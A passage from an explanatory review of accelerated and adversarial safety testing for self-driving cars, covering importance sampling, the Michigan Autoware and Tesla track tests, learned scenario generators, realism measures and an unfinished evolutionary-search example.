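A failure that the scores don't predict can also become rarer than under the 2021 formula. One example is the driving system that doesn't detect cars changing slowly into its lane. At a critical moment where the scores favored a different maneuver, the 2021 formula made the slow lane change half as common as in natural traffic. If the 2023 network outputs 0.999 for the other maneuver, the slow lane change becomes about a thousand times rarer than in natural traffic. The estimate is still unbiased because a crash caused by the slow lane change would get a weight of about 1,000, but the tester will almost certainly never see one.

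Feng and colleagues suggest that other safety measures could replace the scores, including one from the American road safety regulator and one from PEGASUS, a German research project. They also suggest reachability analysis, which calculates every position the vehicles could reach. Any replacement has to cover all the truly critical states. Yang and colleagues instead used dense learning to fit their mix of surrogates to a particular car. Their program stores what it learns in a table rather than a neural network, so it works only when speeds, distances and accelerations come in discrete steps.

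### Later methods

Liu's simulation platform, TeraSim, uses dense reinforcement learning to control how often different kinds of dangerous behavior occur, adjusting these rates as the traffic changes. This extends the 2023 method from a single maneuver to a range of driver errors. The stated speedup of 1,000 to 100,000 times is the same as in the 2023 paper, so it is not evidence of an improvement.

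The 2026 tests of Autoware appear to have gone back to using a formula, although *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* refers to "training" the background vehicles. A formula needs no training and is easier for an outside tester to explain. A more efficient method would also save less testing for a driving system that crashes as often as Autoware.

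*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) trains a network without using criticality scores. For every state, the network learns how to change the probabilities of all the disturbances that could affect the system. Because failures are rare, near failures receive partial credit during training. The program keeps a collection of simulated runs and repeatedly uses the network to propose new ones. A new run always replaces an old one if it has a higher weight. Otherwise, it replaces the old one with a probability equal to the new run's weight divided by the old run's. The network is then trained to make the runs in the collection more likely.

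This training heavily penalizes leaving out a kind of failure, the error that led to underestimates when the 2023 network collected its own data. In an experiment with a pendulum balanced upright, 200 ordinary runs produced no failures, while 200 runs from the trained network included failures on both sides. The estimates were more accurate than the standard methods' on all four systems Delecki and colleagues tried. But the method alters every disturbance at every step, so the weights multiply over the whole run, and a pendulum pushed by a single force is a much easier case than a highway with dozens of vehicles.

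Other recent methods train attackers to find failures and reward them at every step, not only when they cause a crash. *Dynasto* (2026) trains one attacker on a two-lane highway. Its reward compares the current gap with a safe distance based on both vehicles' speeds and maximum braking, and it favors crashes that result from plausible driving. *AuthSim* (2025) adds up scores for three layers (danger, boundary and safety) and keeps its attackers interacting with the tested car through long scenarios. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) lets the tester set how aggressively the learned vehicle behaves.

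Frequent rewards make training easier, but they steer the attacker toward the dangers the designer had in mind. For example, a reward for closing the gap does little to encourage a vehicle to block the tested car's view from a distance. The 2023 reward contains no preference for particular dangers, although the criticality scores reintroduce one through the choice of vehicle and maneuver.

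## What have these tests shown about real driving software?

Most of the driving systems in the experiments so far were simple models that the researchers built themselves. Working driving software is harder to test because it runs slowly, depends on sensors and can fail unexpectedly. Researchers at the University of Michigan have tested two versions of Autoware, an open-source driving system, and one version of Tesla's driving software.

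### A real car on an empty track

In the first of these tests, which Feng and colleagues published in 2023, an older version of Autoware drove a Lincoln MKZ on a closed track with no other vehicles, while a simulator ran a copy of the track full of virtual traffic. This is called augmented-reality testing. The car reports its position by radio, and the simulator places a copy of it among the virtual vehicles, which react to it. The simulator then sends the virtual vehicles' positions back to the real car. The delay averaged 33 milliseconds, in which a car at highway speed travels about a meter. Hitting a virtual vehicle does no damage, so the tester can let the car crash as often as necessary.

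The car's sensors can't detect virtual vehicles. The team wrote software that draws them into the camera images, but Autoware received their positions directly by radio, so the test covered the car's decisions, steering and braking, but not its perception.

The virtual traffic was trained with dense reinforcement learning. The crash-rate estimate reached a relative half-width of 0.3 after about 156 tests on a 4-kilometer highway loop at the American Center for Mobility, and after about 117 at Mcity, the university's urban track. Feng and colleagues estimated that natural traffic would require 2.5 × 10⁷ tests on the highway loop and 2.1 × 10⁷ at Mcity. By the 30/p rule, those figures correspond to crash rates of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per test.

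Reaching that precision in 117 tests would take about 24 crashes if all the crashes had the same weight, and more if the weights differed. The car must therefore have hit a virtual vehicle in at least a fifth of its tests at Mcity.

The method reduced the testing needed by a factor of more than 100,000, compared with about 1,000 to 2,000 on simulated highways. Much of the difference comes from the traffic. Feng and colleagues expected their full traffic model to still require around 10,000 loops, too many for a university team with one car, so they replaced it with simplified traffic based on the IDM and MOBIL driving models, with some randomness added.

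That traffic was probably too gentle. If each highway test was one loop, the car's crash rate was about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per mile, a quarter of the paper's figure of 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ for American drivers. An early open-source system is unlikely to have been four times as safe as a human driver.

### Fourteen driving skills

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* reports much more extensive tests of Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware. The paper is dated October 2026, but its May 2025 preprint gave the same crash rate, so the tested software dates from May 2025 or earlier.

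The first part, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a human driving test and covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. Each skill has its own set of cases. A cut-in case is defined by the gap and the difference in speed between the two vehicles when the other vehicle starts to move over. After that, the other vehicle keeps a constant speed and does not react to the tested car.

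The team graded each case by calculating the gentlest braking that would avoid a crash and comparing it with human braking in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. A case is trivial if it requires less than 0.27 m/s², which about 80% of the human drivers exceeded. It is low-risk up to 1.96 m/s², which 10% exceeded, and medium-risk up to 4.41 m/s², which 1% exceeded. High-risk cases go up to 7.06 m/s², about the limit of the tires on a dry road, and cases beyond that are infeasible. For skills that require speeding up or changing lanes, the team graded cases by the acceleration required or the time available.

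The test leaves out trivial and infeasible cases and samples the high-risk ones most densely. Autoware drove each of the resulting 783 cases three times in simulation, and a single crash in any run meant failing the skill being tested. Autoware passed six skills and failed eight, crashing in 511 of the 2,349 runs.

| Skill | Cases | Runs ending in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
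| Oncoming vehicle entering the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Other vehicle turning left across the path | 99 | 56% |
| Other vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Other vehicle turning right into the path | 72 | 3% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |
| Vehicle cutting in | 36 | 0 |
| Following another vehicle | 40 | 0 |
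| Vehicle drifting in from the next lane | 36 | 0 |
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0 |
| Stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane | 84 | 0 |
| Traffic light | 40 | 0 |

The worst results point to missing abilities rather than poor timing. When an oncoming vehicle entered its lane, Autoware never steered away. It moved sideways by at most 3.4 centimeters across 153 runs, so avoiding a crash, as it did in 44 of them, depended on the geometry of the encounter.

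Some of the test passes are also unconvincing. When a vehicle drifted in from the next lane, Autoware avoided a crash every time, but in 31 of 108 runs it drew partly alongside that vehicle. When following another car, it stayed too far back, typically 8.5 seconds behind, while the paper treats 0.9 to 2.2 seconds as normal for a human.

A pass is supposed to mean, with 95% confidence, that the car would avoid a crash in nearly every situation of that type. This depends on an assumption in Part I, the methods paper, that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. The paper counts fewer cases as similar when the case is riskier, but in the cut-in example it puts the chance of a hidden failure among them at zero. Without the assumption, passing 36 randomly chosen cases would show only that the car fails fewer than about 8% of all cases of that type, with the same confidence. Driving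 software doesn't always perform consistently across similar cases, and one of the faults described below appeared only when two vehicles were in very particular positions.

### Tesla's ten cases

The team also tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving software version 12.5.5 on the real track. The other road users were a dummy car and a dummy child, mounted on robotic platforms low enough for the Tesla to drive over. The only equipment added to the Tesla was a positioning receiver, used to trigger the platforms. The Tesla had to detect the dummies with its own cameras, so this test included perception.

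The software passed all five cases with a vehicle turning left across its path and all five with a child crossing away from a crosswalk, including at least one at each risk level. Five passes out of five aren't enough to certify a skill, since a car that failed 45% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of passing all five.

The result does suggest the Tesla was better than Autoware at these two skills. A system that crashed as often as Autoware did would pass five left-turn cases in a row about once in 60 attempts, and five pedestrian cases in a row about once in 2,300. The comparison is rough because the cars drove at different speeds and only the Tesla faced physical obstacles.

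### Autoware in open traffic

The second part of the assessment, the Driving Intelligence Test, measures the software's crash rate. Autoware drove laps of a simulated Mcity, through intersections and roundabouts, among vehicles that drove naturally except at critical moments. Their natural driving included human errors, calibrated to crash records. Each lap started with new traffic and ended when Autoware crashed or completed the route.

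After about 3,500 laps and 936 hours of computing, Autoware's weighted crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 330 miles. That is about 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware had head-on, sideswipe, angle and rear-end crashes.

Accelerated testing is hardly necessary for a system that crashes this often. By the 30/p rule, measuring its crash rate to a relative half-width of 0.3 would take about 10,000 miles of driving in natural traffic. If a lap is about a mile long, the team drove a third of that distance. Accelerated testing should reduce the required mileage much more for a system about as safe as a human driver, but nobody has yet shown this with a complete driving system.

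Computing time could be an obstacle. Each lap took at least 16 minutes because the simulator had to run the real software. At that pace, testing a safer system that required 50,000 laps would take more than 13,000 hours.

The laps also exposed faults that the team had not designed the test to find. The paper describes three of them:

- At a small roundabout, another vehicle encroached slightly as it entered. Autoware planned a new path around it, hit an internal error, and stayed stuck where it was. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. The team reported the bug to Autoware's developers, who fixed it.
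- When Autoware had the right of way, it did not slow down for a vehicle that was clearly not going to yield. It reacted only once the other vehicle was in its path, which led to several crashes at roundabouts.
- While turning left on a green light, Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection and blocked traffic. It had predicted that a car on the cross street would drive through a red light, because its prediction module ignores traffic lights.

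The roundabout bug is the best evidence that open traffic can reveal bugs that a list of scenarios misses. The competency test included two roundabout skills, but a scripted vehicle would have had to reach exactly the right position to trigger the error. Autoware's manual already listed the traffic-light problem as a known limitation, so it was not a new discovery.

The team then drove laps of the real Mcity track in augmented reality with a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware.Universe. On one lap, a virtual car ran a red light, and the MKZ braked but still hit it. The paper says the crashes were consistent with the simulation, but it gives no crash rate from the track, so the agreement is only qualitative.

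### Why do the two Autoware results differ so much?

The 2023 result at Mcity was about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per test, and the 2026 result was 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile. If each of the 2023 tests was about a mile long, the newer version of Autoware crashed roughly 2,000 times as often as the older one.

The earlier rate is per test and the other is per mile, which could explain some of the difference, but not much. For the two rates to be equal, the car would have to travel only about two and a half feet in each of the earlier tests. Both teams left out perception, so that can't explain the difference.

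The car in the 2023 paper ran different software, which combined Autoware.AI, an earlier version of Autoware, with a separate planning program called OpenPlanner. The newer version isn't necessarily safer, and the planning error at the roundabout may not exist in the older software, but it would be extraordinary for the newer version to be 2,000 times worse.

The traffic is a more likely explanation. The earlier track tests used simplified drivers, while the simulated drivers in the 2026 paper could overlook a neighboring vehicle for some time, run a red light or enter a roundabout without yielding. The 2023 paper, unlike the 2026 one, gives no crash rate for simulated humans in its traffic, so its result can't be compared with a human's.

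The earlier tests may also have missed failures that the criticality scores didn't predict. Suppose the older Autoware had such a fault, and it caused a crash every 330 miles. If each test covered a mile, 117 tests would have a 70% chance of including none of those crashes, and the estimated crash rate would then be far too low.

Nobody has run both versions of Autoware in the same traffic to separate these explanations. Until someone does, the 2023 result is best read as showing that the equipment works on a real track, not how safe Autoware was.

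### What the simulation left out

The team names two main limitations of the 2026 crash rate: Autoware did not have to perceive anything, and the simulated people may not behave like real ones.

In the simulation, Autoware received the exact position of every object. A real car can overlook a pedestrian or misjudge a distance. Such errors would probably add crashes, so the figure of 3.01 × 10⁻³ is likely too low in that respect. Leaving them out would matter most for a system with excellent planning, because they could cause most of its remaining crashes.

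Errors in the simulated drivers could raise or lower the rate. For example, when Autoware stops in the middle of an intersection, whether anyone hits it depends on how quickly the drivers behind react. Recordings of human traffic contain few cars that stop for no visible reason, so the modeler has little data on how drivers react to one. At the roundabout, a real driver who enters without yielding might still brake at the last moment, while a simulated one might not.

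Simulations can therefore mislead in two ways. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator misses failures that would occur on the road, from false alarms, when it produces failures that would not. Of the 235 studies it reviews, 76% tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, but only 61 studies measured agreement between the two in more than one of these areas: sensor data, driving behavior, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A simulator with very realistic camera images could still wrongly predict which tests end in a crash.

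Lambertenghi and colleagues also warn that physical equipment doesn't by itself make a result realistic. They divide a test into six parts: the road and its conditions, the other road users, perception, localization, the car's motion, and the computer with its driving software. In the Michigan augmented-reality tests, the road, localization, motion and computer were real, but the other vehicles were virtual and perception was bypassed. Those tests can show whether the real car brakes as the simulated one does, but they can't resolve either of the two limits that the team names.

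### Other mixed platforms

Some newer platforms replace more of the simulation with physical objects or people. *Real-world Troublemaker* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), from Tongji University in Shanghai, used driverless target cars controlled over a 5G network. In the main experiment, the tested car turned left across the path of an oncoming target car. When a conventional target moved at a constant 3 meters per second, the tested car could brake and let it pass. The new target kept adjusting its speed to maintain the conflict.

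Zhang and colleagues also used importance sampling to choose the starting conditions. They drew 20 from recorded traffic and 20 from a more dangerous distribution. The share of tests with a severe conflict, defined as the two vehicles passing the same point less than 2.3 seconds apart, was 0.2 in the first set and 0.9 in the second. Because the target is a physical object, the tested car can detect it with its own sensors. However, the low speed limits how far the result applies to ordinary traffic, and the share of tests with a severe conflict is not a crash rate.

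*VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger platform, also at Tongji, that mixes real and virtual road users in the same test. The platform includes 14 automated cars, foam-covered driverless vehicles, mannequins, simulated traffic, and people driving remotely from simulators. When the background vehicles became more aggressive, the share of hazardous events, with a time to collision below 2.5 seconds, rose from 2.64% to 5.80%.

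In one of their tests, three real and three virtual cars crossed an intersection using a cooperative planning method that had worked well in simulation. One of the real cars braked more gently than its simulated counterpart had, so another car had to make an emergency stop in the middle of the intersection. All six got through safely, but the method had depended on cars braking exactly as they did in simulation.

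When a safety driver takes over, the platform can also continue the test in simulation from that moment, with the driving software still in control. In one left turn where the safety driver had braked to yield, the software completed the turn safely in the simulation. This could help testers identify unnecessary takeovers, if the simulated drivers react as the real ones would have.

To check the platform's realism, Cui and colleagues repeated five kinds of scenario with real cars and human drivers. The vehicles' paths on the platform and in the real tests had correlations of 0.985 to 0.993. These correlations are limited evidence of realism, because two cars that follow the same road in the same direction will have highly correlated paths even if one reaches the conflict point a second later, which can be the difference between a near miss and a crash. The mixed tests also showed larger oscillations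 than the real ones, which Cui and colleagues attribute mainly to communication delays and simplified vehicle models.

Two platforms combine real and simulated elements in other ways. *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) connects physical robots to the driving simulator CARLA. *Multisource human-in-the-loop digital twin testbed for connected and autonomous vehicles* (2026) lets physical vehicles, virtual vehicles and a person in a driving simulator interact in real time. Simulated people often behave unrealistically, and human drivers could help with that, but they can't drive millions of miles, and they may take risks in a simulator that they would avoid on the road.

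### Do regulators or developers use the method?

Regulators do not appear to require either of the Michigan tests. According to Part I, self-driving cars still have no systematic program of independent testing. In 2024, Henry Liu, who leads Mcity, called on the American government to create a national driver's test for them (Fortune, 2024).

In an opinion piece in The Hill, Mcity says that it has put a range of commercial systems through the Driver's Licensing Test, an earlier version of the competency test, and found several deficiencies that developers needed to correct. The piece mentions only open-source software for the open-traffic test. Waymo, Cruise and Aurora have published descriptions of their safety processes, but most details of their test procedures aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them measures crash rates in deliberately dangerous traffic.

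## Can dangerous scenarios be kept realistic without tracking their probability?

The methods described so far record how much they raise the probability of each dangerous maneuver. Many researchers try to keep the traffic realistic without that record. They train a model on recorded human driving, then change the behavior of one or more background vehicles to make a crash more likely, while penalizing behavior to which the model assigns a low probability.

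### The trade-off between danger and realism

Most of these methods maximize some version of

J = G − λ × D

G is the adversarial gain, a reward for danger such as a small gap or a crash. D is the departure from human driving, and λ sets how heavily the tester penalizes it. If λ is zero, the attacking vehicle does whatever is most dangerous, such as swerving across the median. If λ is very large, it drives like an ordinary person and hardly ever causes a crash.

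When D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered traffic and human traffic, the best solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(G(x)/λ)

where p(x) is the probability of a stretch of traffic x in the model of human driving and q(x) is its new probability. In the earlier cut-in example, a crash had a natural probability of 0.0002. Suppose that a crash earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. With λ = 1, the probability of a crash rises only to 0.0005. With λ = 0.2 it is about 3%, and with λ = 0.1 it is 82%, so a modest change in λ can turn nearly harmless traffic into traffic that usually ends in a crash.

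In this example every crash becomes more likely by the same factor, so the relative frequencies of different types of crash stay the same. Real generators seldom preserve these frequencies, because they usually reward close approaches as well as crashes, and many search for individual scenarios instead of reproducing the whole distribution.

### An attacker trained to drive like a person

*Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2024) puts the penalty into the attacker's training. The paper first fits the IDM and MOBIL driving models, which control the simulated traffic, to recordings from a highway in Los Angeles (the NGSIM dataset) and an intersection (the INTERACTION dataset).

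They then trained a neural network to imitate the recorded drivers. They trained a second network to distinguish the imitation from the recordings, and adjusted the first to make its output harder to distinguish. For the highway, they used only examples of vehicles changing lanes, so the resulting model of human driving probably changes lanes too often.

Finally, they trained an attacker by reinforcement learning. At each time step its reward is

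closeness + collision + 0.02 × naturalness

Closeness is the fraction of the starting distance that the attacker has closed. The collision term is 1 for hitting the tested car and −1 for hitting another vehicle. Naturalness is 1 if the attacker's probabilities match the imitation network's, and falls to 0 as the divergence between them rises to 25. Larger divergences are not penalized further.

The search therefore penalizes unnatural driving only lightly. If the vehicles start 50 meters apart, getting one meter closer counts as much as raising naturalness from 0 to a perfect 1.

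Even so, adding the naturalness term to the attacker's training reduced the rate at which it hit the tested car from 62.84% to 42.17% in 2,000 highway simulations. The attacker's strongest acceleration also fell, from 10.58 to 6.25 m/s², but that is still three times the maximum in the simulated normal traffic and would take a car to 60 miles per hour in just over four seconds.

The tested car ran on the same kind of simple model as the surrounding traffic, not on real driving software, and the fitted settings include a time gap of only half a second behind the car ahead. Its 42% collision rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a better driver would crash.

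Hao and colleagues report that, on a weighted sum of naturalness and danger, their attacker improves on one trained without the naturalness term by 44% on the highway and 1% at the intersection. With a plain average of the separate scores, the improvement is 43% on the highway, but the other attacker leads by 13% at the intersection. They trained only their own attacker to increase the naturalness score, so a higher score shows that the training worked but does not establish that the driving was realistic.

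### Searching inside a learned traffic model

An earlier method, STRIVE, uses the learned model to generate the vehicles' paths as well as to rate how realistic they are. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) describes the model, a neural network trained on nuScenes, a dataset of city driving. The network represents each vehicle's next six seconds as a short list of numbers, and typical numbers produce typical paths. STRIVE starts from a recorded scene and adjusts the numbers for all the background vehicles, penalizing unlikely ones, until a vehicle hits the tested car.

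The recordings contain no crashes, so the model assigns a very low probability to behavior that leads to one. Rempe and colleagues found that a strong penalty on unlikely behavior made crashes hard to produce, so they reduced its weight from 1 to as little as 0.005 for the vehicle closest to hitting the tested car. The penalty keeps the other traffic realistic but barely constrains that vehicle, whose realism depends mostly on the physics of the vehicle model and on paths that the network learned from ordinary driving.

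A simple rule-based driving system crashed in 1.2% of scenes before STRIVE changed them and in 27.4% afterward. For 86.8% of the crashes in the changed scenes, a further search found a path that would have avoided the collision.

The team also compared STRIVE with a method that adjusts one attacker's acceleration and steering without a learned traffic model. The ego vehicle replayed its recorded path in this test. In the 139 scenes where both methods caused a crash, STRIVE's attackers accelerated about half as hard (0.98 m/s² compared with 2.00) and hit the edge of the drivable area less often (10.8% compared with 16.5%). The learned model therefore helps keep attacks realistic, even with its penalty relaxed.

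More recent generators use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a plausible path remains. The program can steer the path toward danger at each step. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula above as its goal, multiplying human probability by an exponential reward. However, it steers the attacker with an approximation that is reliable only in the last steps, so the paths don't follow the formula exactly.

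Researchers tested two learned planners on 25 scenes hand-picked from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving. One vehicle, the attacker, cut in and braked, in whichever order suited the scene. The newer planner had a better driving score than the older one without the attacker (84.65 compared with 80.49) but a worse score with it (53.96 compared with 67.29). Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 4% for both to 26% for the newer planner and 23% for the older. In the cut-in and braking scenarios, both planners only braked and never tried to steer around the attacker.

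*RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compared several such generators on 100 nuScenes scenes, scoring each from 0 to 1 for danger and for realism relative to the other results. When STRIVE controlled ten vehicles instead of two, its danger score rose from 0.68 to 1.00 and its realism score fell from 0.62 to 0.14. With the same change, the paper's own method, which generates a path in one step and then adjusts it, rose from 0.23 to 0.32 for danger and fell from 0.92 to 0.58 for realism.

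Their other results cast doubt on what these collisions show. With five controlled vehicles and no push toward danger, the diffusion model they tested had collisions in 48% of scenes, and their own one-step model in 49%. Adding the push lowered the diffusion model's collision rate to 33%. If a traffic model crashes in about half of scenes without the push, a crash with the push is poor evidence that the push caused it or that human drivers would crash there.

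*Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) keeps the behavior model unchanged and searches for starting arrangements of vehicles that lead to danger. This avoids forcing a driver to act strangely, but the tester still has to know whether such an arrangement occurs on real roads.

### Turning the danger up and down

Testers don't always want the most dangerous scenario. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, built a generator with a setting, ω, that runs from 0 (natural) to 1 (dangerous). It searches for scenarios with a high value of

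ADV^(ω²) + NAT^((1−ω)²)

ADV measures danger by the number of collisions and the smallest time to collision. NAT measures how typical the scenario is, using a statistical model fitted to recordings from highways and intersections. Both run from 0 to 1. The full formula raises this sum to a further power, which does not change which scenario scores highest. The score depends only on naturalness at ω = 0 and only on danger at ω = 1. At ω = 0.5 both terms become fourth roots, which favors scenarios that balance the two. A scenario with 0.5 for each scores 1.68, while one with a danger of 1 and a naturalness of 0.1 scores 1.56.

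The team tested five driving systems in six kinds of scenario, such as a cut-in or a left turn across traffic. The systems were Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, which had perfect knowledge of its surroundings; two neural networks that drive from simulated sensor data; and two rule-based drivers. The table shows the share of scenarios that ended in an accident, averaged over all five systems and separately for Apollo and Highway Agent, one of the rule-based drivers.

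| ω | Five systems | Apollo | Highway Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| 0.3 | 24.0% | 20.9% | 17.5% |
| 0.5 | 29.3% | 25.5% | 20.9% |
| 0.7 | 34.1% | 32.8% | 23.9% |
| 1 | 41.7% | 37.9% | 29.8% |

The setting clearly controls how dangerous the scenarios are. Different settings also produced different types of collision, and the most dangerous setting did not produce them all. In one medium-risk scenario, Interfuser, one of the neural networks, drove into a vehicle that had edged slightly into the lane and almost stopped. A search for the most violent attack could easily miss this fault.

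Yan and colleagues also combine the results into a safety score. Highway Agent scored slightly higher than Apollo on natural scenarios alone (86.21 to 84.35) but far lower on the combined score (61.65 to 85.06). The team concludes that testing only natural scenarios is misleading.

The accident rates suggest the opposite ranking in both cases. Apollo had fewer accidents than Highway Agent in natural scenarios and more at every other setting. The difference may arise because the score also counts near misses and uses only 20 scenarios of each kind at each setting. Each system faced scenarios generated for it, and Highway Agent ran in a different simulator, so the two systems did not take the same test in either comparison.

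The combined score also depends heavily on how the team weighted the settings. They used a bell curve centered on ω = 0.5, which gives that setting about 79% of the total weight and the natural setting about 0.0003%. The team considers balanced scenarios the most informative, but they are not necessarily the most common on the road.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search*, control difficulty without a model of human driving. They trained an attacker in the CARLA simulator to cut in on the tested car, slow it down and hit it, and saved copies of the attacker throughout its training. They then selected copies whose average rewards were evenly spaced, recorded how each drove, and trained another network to reproduce the behavior for any difficulty between 0 and 1.

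The only system tested was a car that had itself learned to drive by reinforcement learning. At a difficulty of 0.2, the attacker changed speed smoothly and barely affected the tested car. At 0.5 the attacker cut in more aggressively, and at 0.8 it kept blocking the car until they collided.

A low difficulty here means that the attacker has not finished learning, so it may be harmless because it is clumsy rather than because it drives like a careful human. The attacker follows smooth curves, which rules out some impossible movements, but Yang and colleagues report no measure of realism and leave the use of human driving data to future work. The difficulty scale is also specific to one tested car, and for another car 0.2 might be harder than 0.5.

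### Why there is no crash rate

The accident rates in the table are not crash rates for ordinary driving, even at ω = 0, because the tester can't calculate a weight for each test. The statistical model in Yan and colleagues' generator estimates how typical a cut-in is compared with other cut-ins, but not how often cut-ins happen per mile. The probability that the search will arrive at any particular cut-in is also unknown.

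Hao and colleagues come closer, because their attacker and their imitation of a human driver both have known probabilities for every action. At each step, a tester could divide the human probability by the attacker's to get a weight. But the attacker departs from human driving throughout the test, so the weights would soon become too uneven to use. The imitation network would also have to be accurate about rare maneuvers, which appeared rarely or never in its training data.

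An engineer who only wants to find and fix faults doesn't need to know how probable each scenario is, and can rerun the same scenarios to check whether a repair worked. The traffic doesn't have to behave exactly as human drivers would for this purpose either. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) argues that a robust planner should also cope with unexpected or imperfect behavior.

The missing probabilities matter when a fix for dangerous scenes makes ordinary ones worse. Rempe and colleagues used STRIVE's scenarios to adjust the settings of their rule-based planner. Its collision rate fell from 68.6% to 51.4% in dangerous scenes but rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in ordinary ones. At these rates, the new settings reduce collisions overall only if more than about 7.5% of scenes are dangerous, far more than a driver would meet on the road. The team reduced the problem by training the planner to recognize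 dangerous situations and use separate settings for them, which kept the collision rate at 4.6% in ordinary scenes and lowered it to 54.3% in dangerous ones.

### Do realism measures measure realism?

There is no agreed way to measure the realism of a scenario. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* that every earlier review they examined named the lack of standard measures as a problem. Another survey, *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), excluded some measures because the studies it covered did not properly explain them.

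Many studies compare the distribution of speeds or accelerations in simulated and recorded traffic. A close match is necessary for realistic traffic but far from sufficient. Suppose a tester takes recordings of a thousand drivers and moves every moment of hard braking to a random time. The distribution of accelerations stays the same, but drivers brake hard on empty roads and fail to brake behind stopped cars. Without its safety network, Yan's roundabout model passed this kind of check, but its simulated cars still crashed far too often.

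The comparison also needs the right baseline. *RIFT* (2025) had no human driving data for its simulated roads, so it compared vehicles' speeds with the target speed preset in CARLA. A good score therefore means that the vehicles drive as the simulator's designers intended. Pal and colleagues report that their attackers' speed, acceleration and jerk deviated from normal driving by 0.36 to 0.38, similar to an earlier generator's results. They give no figure for the same vehicles without the push toward danger, so it is hard to judge how much the push reduced realism.

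Other measures use the distance between each simulated path and the path the recorded driver took. The realism score in Li and colleagues' comparison averages two such distances with the amount of off-road driving and the mismatch in accelerations. If the recorded driver stayed in lane, a simulated driver who changes lanes scores worse, even if one real driver in twenty would have done the same. The score leaves out collisions, so a model that crashes in half of all ordinary scenes can still rank first.

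The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a widely used benchmark, accounts for the different things drivers might have done. It measures how probable the recorded driving is under the simulator's own distribution (*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, 2026). The simulator runs each scene 32 times, and the benchmark combines nine measures of motion, interaction and position on the road (*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, 2026).

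This works well for common behavior, but 32 runs contain very little information about rare behavior. If a dangerous cut-in should happen once in 1,000 runs, the 32 runs of a scene have a 3% chance of including one. If the simulator makes it ten times too rare, the chance falls to 0.3%, and the score hardly changes. The benchmark also scores only selected vehicles. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) therefore adds rates of collisions, off-road driving and traffic violations, and checks the behavior of all moving vehicles.

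Limits on acceleration rule out movements that no car could make, but they still allow behavior that no sane driver would choose, such as driving steadily down the wrong side of the road with zero acceleration. A strict limit can also exclude real behavior, because drivers who are about to crash often brake as hard as they can. Researchers disagree on whether the attacker's acceleration should be low or high. Rempe and colleagues treat low acceleration by the attacker as a sign of plausibility, while *LD-Scene* (2025) counts high acceleration as success for the attacker and low acceleration as success for everyone else.

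Human judges would notice the car on the wrong side of the road, but they can also misjudge what is realistic. Hao and colleagues class T-shaped collisions as counterintuitive and treat their absence as a strength of their method. That may be reasonable on a highway, but they also call these collisions counterintuitive on city streets, where one car hitting the side of another is an ordinary crash. Rempe and colleagues considered collisions from behind unrealistic and removed them before adjusting their planner, although real cars are often hit from behind.

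Even a careful judge can't tell by watching a maneuver whether it happens once in 10,000 miles or once in 10 million. A better check would be to find real drivers in the same situation and count how many made the same maneuver. But recordings of real traffic contain few or no such drivers for the most dangerous situations, so testers would need records of actual crashes.

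## How does an evolutionary algorithm search for dangerous scenarios?

To search for failures with an evolutionary algorithm, a tester supplies a way of writing a scenario as a list of values, a simulator to run it in, and a score for how dangerous it was. The algorithm starts with random scenarios, keeps the more dangerous ones, combines and changes them to make new ones, and repeats this until time runs out. It can do this without recordings of human drivers or a model of the driving system.

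The vocabulary comes from biology. The list of values is called a chromosome, each value is a gene, the current set of scenarios is the population, and each round is a generation. The fitness function is the formula for the score. Crossover means swapping values between two scenarios, and mutation means changing a value at random.

### One generation by hand

Suppose the ego vehicle is catching up with a slower background vehicle in the next lane, which will cut in. Three numbers describe the scenario: the gap g at the start, the difference in speed v, and the time t at which the other car cuts in. The driving system reacts one second after the cut-in and then brakes at 4 m/s² until the speeds match. If the lane change itself takes no time, the smallest distance between the cars is

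d = g − v × t − v × 1 − v²/8

The three subtracted terms are the distances the ego vehicle gains before the cut-in, during the reaction time, and while braking. A negative result means a crash. Real driving software has no such formula, so the tester has to run a simulation to get each score.

The first generation consists of four random scenarios.

| Scenario | Gap (m) | Speed difference (m/s) | Start of cut-in (s) | Smallest distance (m) |
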